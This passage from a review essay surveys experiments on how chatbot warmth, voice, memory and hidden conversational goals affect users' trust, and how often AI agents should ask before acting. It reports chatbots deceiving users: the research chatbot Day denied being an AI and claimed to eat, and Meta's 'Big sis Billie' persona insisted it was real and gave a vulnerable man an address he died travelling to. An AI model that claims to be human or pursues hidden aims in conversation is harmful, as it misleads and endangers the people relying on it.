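The researchers used these comments to design a more human-like chatbot and tested it on 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They changed two groups of features, separately and together. With the first group, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local name equivalent to "Alex", used informal language, and varied the speed and length of its replies. With the second, it was warmer and more empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

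The chatbot with both groups of features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the plainest version. The changes had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious it seemed. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues write that human-likeness rose in all the countries they sampled, but in their country-level results the combined version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States and no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so the study could easily have missed a small rise.

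The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People entrusted almost exactly as many points to the most human-like version as to the plainest. The gap was 0.002 standard deviations, and with about 600 people per version, the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations. This is much better evidence of no effect than a null result from a small experiment.

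People did send more messages to the human-like version than to the plain one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The human-like version also wrote more, which may have encouraged longer conversations. A company that judged the design by usage would call it a success, and might wrongly conclude that users had come to trust the product.

The average seemed to mask differences between countries. Brazilian participants said they trusted the human-like chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In Japan, the version with a name and informal style but no added warmth lowered stated trust and made people less keen to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with human-like machines may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. That is plausible, but the researchers made many comparisons between small groups and treat the country results as exploratory.

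The trust game also misses much of what people use chatbots for, because it measures whether someone expects a partner to share, which is closer to benevolence than to ability. A person might entrust few points to a chatbot and still believe its tax advice. The conversations were also in text and had little at stake, so they don't rule out an effect of voice, or of warmth towards someone seeking medical advice.

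### Warmth, empathy and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a chatbot's friendliness and capability separately. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers used the chatbot's instructions to set two of its traits to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For about half of the participants, the traits were warmth and competence. For the others, they were cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling).

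The table shows how much ratings rose on a seven-point scale when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Human-likeness | Stated trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change | No significant change |

The chatbot's warmth had the largest effect on how human it seemed, and its competence had the largest effect on how much people trusted it. People found a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings more human but no more trustworthy. They trusted a chatbot somewhat more when it understood their feelings. Understanding a user's situation is partly a skill, so the effect of empathy on trust seems to depend on whether it looks like competence.

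Users were probably partly right to trust the more competent chatbot more, since one instructed to be less capable is likely to give worse answers. The effect of warmth is more troubling because it raised trust by 0.60 points with competence held at the same setting. Nearly all of that rise, 0.54 points, came between the minimal and medium levels, so an ordinary polite chatbot may already gain most of the extra trust that warmth can bring.

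Participants tried nine combinations of traits in turn, which probably made the differences more obvious. People who use one chatbot at work have no colder version to compare it with. Mao and colleagues' experiment was closer to ordinary use because each person saw only one version of the AI panel beside a Reddit post.

Besides the rise in perceived versatility described in the opening section, there were hints of two other effects. Before correction for multiple tests, the panel with three functions instead of one seemed slightly more intelligent (*p* = 0.043), and the panel that gave a reason seemed slightly more benevolent (*p* = 0.021). But Mao and colleagues ran 12 such tests, and at a 5% threshold chance alone would produce 0.6 false positives on average, so these effects may be small but real, or just luck. A quarter of the people who were shown a reason also didn't notice it, so it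 can't have done much to their trust.

### Who takes the model's advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined whether people who attribute a mind to a model are more willing to follow it. They asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and then its capacity for 20 other mental states. Ten of these related to intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten to experience, such as fear, happiness and guilt.

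The same people also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers could control how accurate it was. Half of the participants took the quiz before rating ChatGPT's mind, and half took it afterwards.

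Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About 43% were certain it was not conscious, while the rest allowed at least some possibility that it was. The advice disagreed with a participant's first answer on 39% of the questions, and in those cases people switched 58% of the time.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice considerably more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often. The correlation between attributing consciousness to ChatGPT and taking its advice was −0.10. Colombatto and colleagues calculated that the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. The data only slightly favoured no correlation over a correlation in either direction, so they could not establish that the true correlation was negative.

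People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of +0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often in the quiz. A survey alone would have suggested that people who see ChatGPT as more conscious rely on it more.

These results make it hard to treat mind attribution as a single dimension. If attributed intelligence and attributed experience go with opposite changes in reliance, a single score for "having a mind" would combine the two and might show no relationship with reliance. A single dimension may still describe how people rank babies, frogs and robots, but it would poorly predict who follows a chatbot's advice.

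All of this evidence is correlational, however. People may follow ChatGPT's advice because they think it is intelligent, but those who already like using it may both rate its intelligence highly and take its advice. People who have just followed its advice 20 times may also overstate its intelligence to justify having done so. An experiment would need to change how intelligent the model seems while keeping the advice the same.

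The experiment shows who defers to a model, but following the advice in this quiz does not amount to over-reliance. Participants' first answers were right 62.7% of the time and the advice 62.5% of the time, so someone who switched at every disagreement would have scored about the same, on average, as someone who never switched.

### Warm answers and the decision to check

Over-reliance does appear when a chatbot is wrong and users could check its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further or look anywhere else online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

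About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, whose initial answers gave the same information but added emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" One question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito. *Anopheles* is a whole genus of insects, so a careful reader could have rejected that answer without opening another page.

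When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it, so someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 67% of the warm one's. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as warmth increasing over-reliance. But the estimated effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though just short of significance (*p* = 0.057), and the effect across all answers was not significant (*p* = 0.077). Most likely, warmth makes people somewhat more inclined to agree whether or not the chatbot is right, which helps them if the chatbot is reliable and harms them if it isn't.

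Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Most participants did the same thing for every question, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. The researchers describe this as prior trust, but they measured it after the quiz, when people who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake might well have reported less trust. Checking may therefore have affected trust, as well as trust affecting checking.

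The people who checked ordinary websites were no more accurate. Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy, though the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to do so. They had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake. The earlier calculation about delegating tasks assumed that a four-minute check catches every error. If it catches only some, checking is worth less, and a user who has checked may be confident in a wrong answer.

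### Which cues people want for which task

The manner people prefer in an assistant depends on its task. Hüholt (2026) and colleagues studied this in three experiments, included in Hüholt's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*. In the first, 113 people watched demonstrations of a plain chatbot and a human-like one, which said "I", greeted the user, expressed concern and used emoticons. For an agent that discussed mental health problems, 63% chose the human-like version, but for one that controlled lights and heating at home, 70% chose the plain version.

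In the second experiment, 153 participants rated how much agency and experience they would need from a partner in four tasks. Two tasks were more typical of people (judging moral responsibility and discussing a mental health condition) and two were more typical of computers (coding and searching for information). Participants reported a greater need for experience in the first pair, at 4.14 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.36 in the second. The need for agency, which included the ability to plan actions, was the same in both pairs, at about 6.1. People seem to want a partner that can plan well in any task, but they want signs of feeling only in some tasks.

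In the third experiment, 179 students carried out tasks of both kinds with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Without instruction from the researchers, the model used about four times as much emotional language on the moral and mental health tasks as on the coding and search tasks, and its wording became less analytical. Students trusted it slightly less on the moral and mental health tasks, by 0.16 points. Students who perceived more agency in the model also tended to trust it more, while perceived experience was more weakly linked to trust. These links are correlations, as are Colombatto and colleagues' results, and they point in the same direction.

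Users' preference for a cue does not show that it helps them calibrate their trust. Someone with a mental health problem may prefer a chatbot that expresses concern, and be more comfortable using it, whether or not its advice is sound. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76% of participants said they would like a more human-like AI in future. When the researchers built one, people talked to it more but did not entrust it with more points.

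### Why the results differ

Voice raised ratings of accuracy, and warmth raised stated trust, but the trust game and the questions with Theta, which recorded what people did, showed no overall effect. Stated trust can still be some guide to behaviour. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, people's trust in the advice on that task correlated at 0.58 with how often they took it, so stated trust accounted for about a third of the variation in advice-taking.

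A cue can also change one belief about a system and not another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of attributed intelligence raises advice-taking by 4 percentage points and each extra point of attributed experience lowers it by 1. If a cue raises intelligence by *I* points and experience by *E* points, advice-taking changes by

4*I* − *E*.

If Colombatto and colleagues' correlations reflect causes, which nobody has shown, making a chatbot seem to feel more without making it seem more intelligent would slightly reduce reliance. Reliance would stay the same if perceived intelligence rose by a quarter of a point for every point of perceived experience. These predictions fit the null result in six countries, where the chatbot seemed more human but no more intelligent.

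Chen and colleagues' companion video raised both kinds of attribution by 0.53 points, so the formula predicts a rise in agreement of about 1.6 percentage points. Viewers of that video agreed with Theta 0.8 percentage points more often than people who had seen no video. But each group's estimate was uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a rise of 1.6. Some null results in this field may be missed effects of this size. Such effects would hardly matter to one user, but they could add up to a great many unchecked errors in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

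The product and the stakes matter too. A friendly tone that suits a conversation about dinner may seem out of place in software that adjusts the heating. Most of the participants also risked little. A wrong answer about the population of Colombia has no consequences outside the quiz, while a wrong answer about a drug dose could do real harm. These experiments can't show whether tone matters less to people when they have more to lose, or matters more if they are frightened and want reassurance.

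The largest gap is that none of the experiments followed the same users for weeks. Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes people credit models with less of a mind. Chen and colleagues' first group of participants rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.58 in November 2024, and a second group rated them at 5.22 in August 2025, although the models had improved in the meantime. In the follow-up, companion-video viewers who had already worked with Theta's answers gave it a cognitive rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 from those who had not. Sundar's action route would predict this, since people had begun to judge the system by its work, and half of Theta's answers were visibly poor.

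A system that performs well or remembers its users might have the opposite effect. People's tendency to judge spoken answers as more accurate could fade as voice interfaces become common, or grow if they have talked to the same system every evening for a year.

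## Companion chatbots that seem to have aims of their own

People use companion chatbots mainly for conversation, often for months. A companion may ask about something the user mentioned last week, or return to a subject the user has tried to drop. Users can easily conclude that it wants something from them. They may be partly right, because the company that runs a chatbot can give it goals that users never see.

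### A month with Day

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied this with a companion chatbot called Day, which 22 adults talked to for about a month in the summer of 2025. The participants averaged 24 years old and heard about the study by word of mouth. They had to complete only eight five-minute chats, but on average they spent 3.4 hours talking to Day. They knew from the start that it was an AI imitating a person, but not that it had a plan for each conversation.

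Before each chat, one language model read everything the participant and Day had written to each other. It produced a psychological profile, a list of shared memories, advice on how to talk to that person and a set of goals. A second model followed this plan when writing Day's replies. For one participant who often felt guilty, the goals included understanding where the guilt came from and how it affected their relationships.

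Each plan used one of two strategies. With the persistent strategy, Day stayed on a subject and kept asking probing questions even when people tried to deflect them. With the topic-switching strategy, it jumped between subjects to learn new things about people. The researchers moved everyone from the first strategy to the second on 22 July and back on 22 August, so 18 of the 22 participants talked to both versions.

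Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. A student of Korean literature felt "pushed" by the persistent version, which kept returning to law school after she tried to change the subject. The topic-switching version also seemed to take over, and a game developer complained that it moved on "every 5 answers". He found the persistent version more personable, though, because it seemed to want to know more about him.

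Some people liked it when a chatbot steered the conversation. An engineering student said that ChatGPT simply agreed with her when she vented, which made her spiral. When Day told her it was more curious about something else, her train of thought changed. She cited this as an example of Day having "a mind of its own".

Persistence stopped suggesting intention if it went on too long. Eight participants said that Day felt fake when it kept returning to the same topics, because they began to see a script. Memory was a more reliable sign of agency, and Yun and colleagues consider it the strongest one in the study. It could also be unsettling. A business analyst said that no friend would remember so much about her.

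Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions, which is a form of reliance, though very little was at stake. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others stopped mid-chat to meditate.

The study is better evidence of how people interpret a chatbot's behaviour than of which strategy makes it seem more agentic. The researchers assigned the strategies by date rather than at random, so people's growing familiarity with Day could explain some of the differences. Both versions also had instructions to say when they were bored and to change the subject if they liked, which made the two strategies less distinct.

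### Right about the plan, wrong about whose it was

Clippy only seemed to follow its users' work, but Day did have goals for each conversation, so the users who suspected an agenda were right. They were wrong only if they thought the goals were Day's own, because the researchers had chosen the kind of goals and a model had filled in the details.

Day's instructions also barred it from identifying itself as an AI and required it to behave as though it had a body that could eat, sleep and feel pain. When a historian asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI and asked whether she was feeling all right.

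These claims seem to have damaged trust. Five participants objected to Day describing physical actions such as making coffee. The literature student wished Day had admitted it couldn't eat lunch, because the lie made her feel less immersed in the conversation. Another participant said he would distrust any AI that pretended to be a real person. People who know they are talking to software may enjoy a human-like manner but still resent claims they know are false.

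Inconsistency also bothered people. A marketer who spoke Italian with Day called it her "bestie", but it later asked about her thesis as if for the first time and switched from feminine to masculine grammar. She told Day that it was suspicious. The researchers' account describes a feeling of betrayal, which fits Vanneste and Puranam's theory. But a language model helped write that account, so only the quoted messages are good evidence of her reaction.

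### Showing users the plan

At the end of the month, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 40 minutes. They went through the participant's own chats, then showed extracts from other people's. Finally, they revealed Day's profile of the participant, along with its stored memories, advice to itself and goals. All 22 participants saw their earlier conversations differently afterwards.

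Some participants felt more in control. Twelve wanted to set their own limits, such as telling Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. Others were disenchanted, as if they had noticed a puppet's strings. The literature student became more suspicious, saying that Day now looked like "the mastermind of our conversation", but she also thought that seeing its plan would have helped her organise her replies.

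A small calculation with invented figures shows why trust can fall when disclosure works. Suppose that a user begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that a chatbot notices their mood. They expect one that notices to change the subject 90% of the time when they are uncomfortable, and one that doesn't to do so 20% of the time. After two well-timed changes of subject, their estimate rises to

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²) ≈ 95%.

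The user then learns that the chatbot has instructions to change the subject often, whatever their mood. If it would have changed the subject 90% of the time anyway, the two occasions are no evidence that it noticed anything, and the estimate returns to 50%, even though the chatbot is no worse than before.

One of Day's participants made almost the same correction. They had believed Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, then realised that the topic-switching version never went deeper with anyone. Three others laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence Day.

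The 16 participants who still credited Day with adapting to them were partly right, because its instructions included noticing when a user lost interest, and its planning model read each person's earlier chats. Anyone who decided that everything had been scripted would have overcorrected and trusted Day too little. But the instruction to notice a lack of interest also included drawing the user back in, so Day's attentiveness, though a real ability, was poor evidence of benevolence.

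An accounting consultant dismissed the whole disclosure, saying that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. The comparison is fair for most of how Day works, such as which model wrote the replies, but much weaker for the goals, because a vacuum cleaner has no goals concerning its owner.

Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", which lets users see a chatbot's current strategy and memories on request, and change them. This would suit the participant who preferred not to know, because he feared he would spend every chat looking for "hooks". But it depends on users suspecting that there is something to see. The interviews don't show how much trust rose or fell overall, and participants may have been polite about Day because they were talking to the people who built it.

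### A persona that claimed to be real

A user who thinks a chatbot is a person has no reason to look up its settings. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot he knew from Facebook Messenger. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) describes it as a variant of a persona Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. In romantic chats, the chatbot had repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and given him an address.

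Wongbandue fell while hurrying in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, and he died in hospital. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March and his death to 28 March.

His family gave Reuters the transcripts and said they wanted to warn people about exposing vulnerable users to such companions. His daughter Julie said she could understand a bot trying to hold someone's attention, perhaps to sell them something, but she called it "insane" for a bot to say "Come visit me". According to Reuters (2025), Meta declined to comment on the death and didn't address questions about why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people or start romantic conversations. It did say that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

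The fall was an accident. The transcripts show that the chatbot claimed to be real and invited him to visit, though one case can't show how often people believe such claims. The chatbot had little actual autonomy, since it only wrote messages. The danger was that a person might believe the messages and act on them, and he had an address to go to.

Day also denied being an AI, but its users had consented to talk to one, and its denials mostly amused or annoyed them. Another user can believe the same claim and travel because of it. An AI label at the start of a chat, which California's companion-chatbot law now requires in some cases, helps less if the character later contradicts it.

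### How much of a self makers want to show

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to "pretend to be human or have feelings", but to respond naturally to pleasantries. If a user says they feel sad and asks how the assistant is, OpenAI recommends a reply such as "I'm chugging along as always", followed by a question about the user. It rejects a joke about cosmic rays getting the assistant down, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that a language model has no feelings, as unnatural and lacking in empathy.

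The distinction is hard to maintain even in OpenAI's own examples. When a user calls the assistant their favourite AI, the assistant in the recommended reply says that the compliment "means a lot" and that it looks forward to more conversations. Most people would take this as good manners, but someone already attached to the chatbot might take it literally.

The rule about feelings is also a default, so a user or an outside developer can override it with an explicit instruction. A company could therefore, in principle, use an OpenAI model for a character that claims to be lonely. By contrast, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a rule, added in October 2025, that nobody can override. It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In August 2026 OpenAI added guidance on relationships with teenagers and a section on being clear about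 capabilities and limits.

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems. Jang doesn't think science can settle the first question without clear tests, but social scientists can study the second, which affects users now. Comșa (2026) makes much the same case for studying perceived consciousness.

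Jang aims for "warmth without selfhood". The assistant can use familiar words such as "think" and "remember", because they help non-technical people understand what is happening. It should not have an invented past, romantic interests, a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself, which Jang believes would invite confusion and unhealthy dependence. By this standard, Day and Billie both had far too much selfhood.

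Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warns in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) of "Seemingly Conscious AI", a system that convincingly imitates a conscious being without being one. He thinks developers could build it within a few years by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of experience, apparent desires and the freedom to set goals and act on them. In a shorter version published in The Japan Times, *The conscious AI is coming* (2025), he fears that people will believe in the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship.

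Jang and Suleyman agree that companies should build products that serve people, without inventing an inner life for those products, and that appearances matter most for now. They disagree about how often to break the illusion that a product has one. Jang finds that reminding users they are talking to "just" a language model "gets old and distracting". Suleyman wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps because the law requires them to.

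They also disagree about where the appearance of a self comes from. Suleyman argues that it will arise only if someone engineers it. Jang writes that a model's behaviour reflects both deliberate choices and the unintended ways those choices generalise. Day's refusals give Jang's view some support. Participants saw them as Day setting boundaries, but the researchers hadn't designed them and suspected that they came from the model provider's safeguards.

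Suleyman's aim of maximising usefulness "while minimizing markers of consciousness" is also difficult to achieve because several of his markers are what make an assistant useful. An agent that remembers a project, divides it into steps and works without constant approval is more valuable than one that doesn't. He partly recognises this problem, noting that the fewer approvals a system needs, the more it will seem to have real agency. A designer can remove an assistant's claims of loneliness without making it less useful, but not its memory or planning.

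### When denying a self may mislead

The two companies' approaches differ most when a user asks whether the chatbot is conscious. OpenAI wants the model to acknowledge that the question is complex and that there is no agreed definition or test. In the October 2025 Model Spec, it marks "Yes, I am conscious" as a violation. Jang admitted in 2025 that the models often simply answered "no", contrary to the policy. Suleyman gives "As an AI model I don't have consciousness" as an example of what a product might say.

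Critics argue that nobody knows enough for a chatbot to flatly deny being conscious. In *James Diacoumis's Shortform*, Diacoumis welcomes OpenAI's move towards expressing uncertainty and gives two main reasons besides accuracy. If a model were conscious, training it to deny its experience would be a serious ethical matter, and it would also teach a system whose honesty people depend on to say false things about itself.

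Suleyman says there is "zero evidence" of AI consciousness today and calls research on model welfare premature and dangerous. Some people at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, take the possibility more seriously. Goodrich's *If a Computer Could Speak, We Could Not Understand It* quotes an employee who thought it prudent, given "our massive uncertainty", to consider that developers might end up creating some form of consciousness. The remark shows that people who build these systems disagree about whether the question is open, though it is one employee's view and not company policy.

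In *CEO of Microsoft AI's "Seemingly Conscious AI" Post*, an online discussion of Suleyman's essay, one participant objected that something can matter even if it is hard to detect. Another answered that consciousness might be important but still too ill-defined to base serious decisions on. Both can be right, and a maker may have to decide how its chatbot talks before anyone settles whether it is conscious.

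The honesty objection is a strong argument against a confident "no", but it doesn't support a confident "yes". Nor does it justify the claims about Day's lunch or Billie's apartment, which were false on any theory of consciousness. An uncertain answer is the most accurate of the three, but a lonely user who hears that nobody knows may take it as a hint that the answer is yes.

Goals are different, because what a chatbot's instructions contain is usually a factual question. If Day had followed Suleyman's advice, dropped the talk of boredom and presented itself as an AI with no desires, it would have seemed to have less of a self, but the hidden plan to explore someone's guilt would still have steered the conversation. A chatbot without desires can still pursue its maker's aims, so telling users that it wants nothing may reassure people who should be asking about those aims.

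### Whether such rules change what users believe

Makers can affect how much of a mind people see in a chatbot, as Chen and colleagues did with their companion video. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' warmer chatbot did not seem significantly more conscious. This suggests that Jang's warmth without selfhood is possible, at least in a short chat.

Neither experiment tested a rule like those in the Model Spec, and the Day study suggests that such a rule would probably have modest effects. Participants knew that Day was an AI and saw its written plan, yet they kept saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, which means treating a system as a social partner while remembering that it is artificial. A reader replying to Jang's essay made a similar point about companion users, writing that "We aren't confused about the nature of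 these relationships".

If that is true of most users, a rule against claiming feelings will change few beliefs and will mainly benefit the minority who take such claims literally. The average effect across all users could then be close to zero even though the rule matters a great deal to a few. A fair test would give people the same companion chatbot for several weeks and vary only whether it denies being conscious, expresses uncertainty or avoids the subject. It would also analyze separately the people who were lonely or unsure what the chatbot was at the start.

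If the appearance of a mind is part of what makes companion chatbots appealing, a company that tones it down could lose users to one that doesn't. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), a study of users and non-users of companion chatbots, found that people who saw the chatbots as more conscious and human-like had more positive opinions of them and reported greater social benefits. This is only a correlation, and people may come to see more of a mind in a companion because they enjoy it.

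## Ask first or act: experiments on how much an agent does alone

Unlike a companion chatbot, an AI agent acts in the user's name, and people can find it too passive or too autonomous. Supervising an agent that asks before every step may take nearly as much attention as doing the work, while users of an agent that never asks find out what it did only afterwards. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech for *Assistant or Actor?*. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully and 5% to do everything by hand. Most preferred something in between, with 42% happy to share control and 33% wanting to keep most of it and get occasional help.

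Agents have tended to do too much alone. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. Checking at the end works for a draft report, which the user can throw away, but it is too late for an email the agent has already sent.

### Scales of autonomy

Human factors researchers have long graded how much a machine does by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to AI agents, grading autonomy from A.0 to A.5. At A.0, the system can act only as a person dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but needs a person's input for critical decisions.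 At A.5, it does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider A.5 a desirable goal unless the system is well aligned, limited in ability and unable to affect much outside a contained setting.

They separately grade an agent's "efficacy", its power to change its surroundings. A financial adviser that recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that carries out trades worth millions. Efficacy also depends on where the agent operates, including whether anyone can reverse what it does there.

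*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the user's role. Its example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and leads the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, then shares the work; the user can take over any part |
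| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research but asks which topics the user wants to explore |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report; the user can only watch the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues use the same model and tools at all five levels because they treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before each action. Researchers can therefore vary how often an agent asks without changing the model.

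An agent may also stop to ask because it lacks information. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether models ask when they should, distinguishes these cases from actions that need the user's authorisation. A travel assistant without a travel date has to ask for one, however much autonomy it has. Its designer can choose whether it then books the trip or asks for approval first.

### Filing a travel request

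Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested two versions of a chatbot on employed adults in Germany. Participants played an employee and asked the chatbot to file a business trip request. One version filed the request as soon as it had enough details, while the other first repeated the details and waited for the user to confirm them. The abstract lists 451 participants, but the analysis includes 462.

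Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their own autonomy, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness. Asking for confirmation did not significantly affect any of these ratings. After correction for multiple tests, the *p*-value was 0.213 for transparency and 1.000 for each of the other four.

When Hennekeuser and colleagues analysed all five ratings together, the difference between the two versions was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). It accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in the combination of ratings that best separated the groups. They don't report each group's average ratings, so we can't tell which version people preferred.

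In this experiment, "perceived autonomy" refers to how much freedom users felt they had, measured by their ratings of statements such as "I could control how the tasks were done". Because the experiment didn't measure how independent the chatbot seemed, it can't show whether acting without confirmation raised the chatbot's perceived agency.

Age mattered more than confirmation for ratings of transparency and usefulness. Younger participants rated the chatbot higher on both, whichever version they used. Age did not significantly change the effect of asking for confirmation, so the results don't support showing older users more confirmation prompts. Hennekeuser and colleagues also discuss age differences in autonomy and ease of use, but neither was significant in their corrected tests.

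The task may explain why confirmation made so little difference. Participants had come to file a travel request and supplied the details themselves. The chatbot then either filed the request without asking or waited for them to tell it to go ahead. The trip was fictional, so a mistake would have had no real consequences for them. People may care more about confirmation when an agent writes something they haven't seen or might reveal something they would rather keep private.

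### Asking only about sensitive messages

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, tested an agent that could either ask first or act alone. It spoke for each of 450 Americans in a group chat with two simulated colleagues at a weekly meeting or two simulated relatives discussing a family trip. Beforehand, participants gave the agent three facts it could use and three they did not want the others to know, such as an embarrassing habit at work.

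The researchers gave one version of the agent all six facts, a discreet version only the three it could share, and a third version none. They also varied when the agent asked for approval: before every message, never, or only when a separate model flagged a message as possibly sensitive. Each of the nine combinations had 50 participants.

People trusted the agent less when it used everything it knew. That version wrote at least one private fact into its messages in every participant's chat, although people who had to approve a message could remove the fact before the group saw it. The table, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' estimates, shows how many points lower trust in that version was than in the other two, on a seven-point scale.

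| When the agent asked | Compared with an agent that knew nothing | Compared with the discreet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before every message | −0.97 | −0.88 |
| Only about sensitive messages | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Never | −0.74 | −0.95 |

Asking only about sensitive messages made the loss much smaller. The reduction was statistically significant in the comparison with the discreet agent and just short of significance in the other comparison.

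Most of the reduction in the trust gap came from higher trust in the agent that used the private facts. People trusted it 0.49 points more when it asked selectively than when it asked about everything. Roughly a third of the reduction came from lower trust in the discreet agent, which people trusted about 0.23 points less when it asked selectively. Selective asking therefore helped only when the agent had something to reveal. Among people whose agent knew nothing about them, selective asking raised privacy concern by about one point out of seven compared with asking every time. That agent had no private facts to ask about, so it probably sent its messages without any review.

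Zhang and colleagues used a questionnaire to examine why selective asking helped. When the agent always asked, using the private facts lowered trust partly because people noticed sensitive information in its messages and partly because they felt less in control. Selective asking did not significantly change whether they noticed the information, but it raised their sense of control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Each extra point of control went with 0.42 points more trust, so control accounts for about

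0.48 × 0.42 ≈ 0.20

of the 0.49-point gain. Finding the agent more useful may account for a similar amount, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. People answered the questions about control and trust in the same survey, so those who already liked the agent may have rated it highly on both.

Surprisingly, people felt more in control when the agent asked them less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constantly giving approval is tiring and shifts responsibility onto the user. That is plausible for a passive agent, but each agent in this experiment wrote only five messages, which is hardly enough to tire anyone. People may also have taken a well-timed question as a sign that the agent understood what mattered to them. If so, an agent could gain trust by asking at the right moment even if its questions didn't protect the user any better.

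Selective asking did not clearly give people more protection. For all 150 people whose agent used the private facts, at least one of those facts appeared in the messages it wrote, but 56 people (37%) said afterwards that they had seen nothing sensitive. When the agent asked selectively, 34 of 50 people noticed sensitive details, compared with 31 of 50 when it always asked. Zhang and colleagues argue that selective asking made people notice more, but the difference was only three people. Of those who noticed, 28 in the selective group and 30 in the always-ask group removed at least one sensitive detail.

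The experiment also made the model that detected sensitive messages look better than it was. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants because the model had missed private information and never given them a correct warning, and three more because it had raised only false alarms. Users of a real product would encounter these failures, and someone who expects an agent to ask about anything sensitive may stop checking the messages it sends without asking.

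### An email sent without a preview

The students in Pochampally and colleagues' main experiment felt much more strongly about being asked. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. The version in the experiment sent email and wrote files without showing them to the user first. Each student completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each.

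| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
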